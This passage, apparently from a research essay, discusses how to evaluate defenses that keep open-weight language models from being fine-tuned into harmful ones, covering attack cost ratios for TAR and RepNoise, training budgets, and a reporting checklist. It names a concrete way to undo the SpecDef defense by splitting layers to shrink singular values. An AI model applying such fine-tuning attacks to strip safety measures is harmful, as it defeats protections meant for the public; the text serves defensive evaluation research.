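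Smaller tests are enough for the first stage. With 200 prompts, the standard error of a 50% harmful score is about 3.5 points, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 prompts. One capability test can also replace several. Hossain and colleagues found that when an attack lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy by at least 10%, scores on four other tests of general ability also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. The final comparison should use new prompts.

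### Every defense fails with enough training

Developers can reasonably object that no defense could pass a test that sets no limit on the attacker's data and computing power. Someone with enough of both could train a harmful model from scratch, so showing that a defense eventually fails may be weak evidence about its value.

Research on adversarial inputs has the same problem. If an attacker can change an image without limit, every attack should succeed, so Carlini and colleagues recommend measuring how large a change the attack needs rather than how often it succeeds. An attack that still fails without limits is probably faulty. For fine-tuning, the corresponding measure is how much training the attack needs. An attack that can't make even the undefended model harmful needs to be fixed before it can be used to test the defense.

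The useful claim is then how much a defense adds to the attacker's cost:

added cost = lowest cost of breaking the defended model / lowest cost of breaking the undefended model

The number of steps each model takes to pass the threshold should come from the best settings found for that model. In the learning-rate tests by Rosati and colleagues, this gives a ratio of defended to undefended steps of about 6.6 for TAR (66 compared with ten) and three for RepNoise. These ratios are imprecise because the reported step counts suggest that the models were measured only every ten steps, so the undefended model may have passed the threshold sooner.

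A ratio can also make a small amount of extra training sound large. TAR added 56 steps, which is very little training. A paper should also report the absolute amount of extra training an attack needs and compare it with the attacker's alternatives. Rosati and colleagues exclude attackers who have the resources to train a model from scratch or to distill one (train a new model on the original's outputs), which limits how much protection is worth claiming.

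For most attackers, that limit is very far away. The longest attacks by Zloczower and colleagues processed at most 13.8 million tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion, roughly a million times as many. A defense that made the attack a thousand times longer would still leave it about a thousand times shorter than training the model again. The limit may be much lower if the attacker can fine-tune a similar undefended model.

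The attack that needs the least compute may also avoid the extra steps. SpecDef's rescaling increases the largest singular value of some weight matrices, which is the most that a matrix can stretch its input. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker can undo this by splitting each layer into k layers, which reduces the largest value from M to its k-th root. If M is one million, splitting each layer into three reduces it to 100. The larger model requires extra compute, but this may be far less than the compute needed to train the defended model unchanged. Estimates of how much compute a defense adds will therefore be too high if they leave out a more efficient attack.

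### What a paper should report

Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference and found that none reported every item they recommend. For a defense against fine-tuning, readers need at least:

- **The intended user:** a provider that controls training or a developer that releases the weights, and the limits on the fine-tuner that the claim assumes.
- **The training settings:** every peak learning rate, the schedule and warm-up, the optimizer, the batch size, and either full fine-tuning or the LoRA rank and scale factor.
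- **The training budget:** steps, tokens and distinct examples, with the share of harmful data.
- **The search:** how the researchers chose the settings, and the number of trials and seeds for the defended and undefended models.
- **The curves:** harmfulness and capability throughout training for both models, starting before the first step.
- **The point of failure:** the mildest settings at which the defense failed, or the harshest ones it withstood.
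- **The added cost:** the cost of the cheapest successful attack on each model, with the harmfulness threshold and capability requirement that define success.
- **The code and the defended model:** enough for others to try attacks that the developers did not consider.
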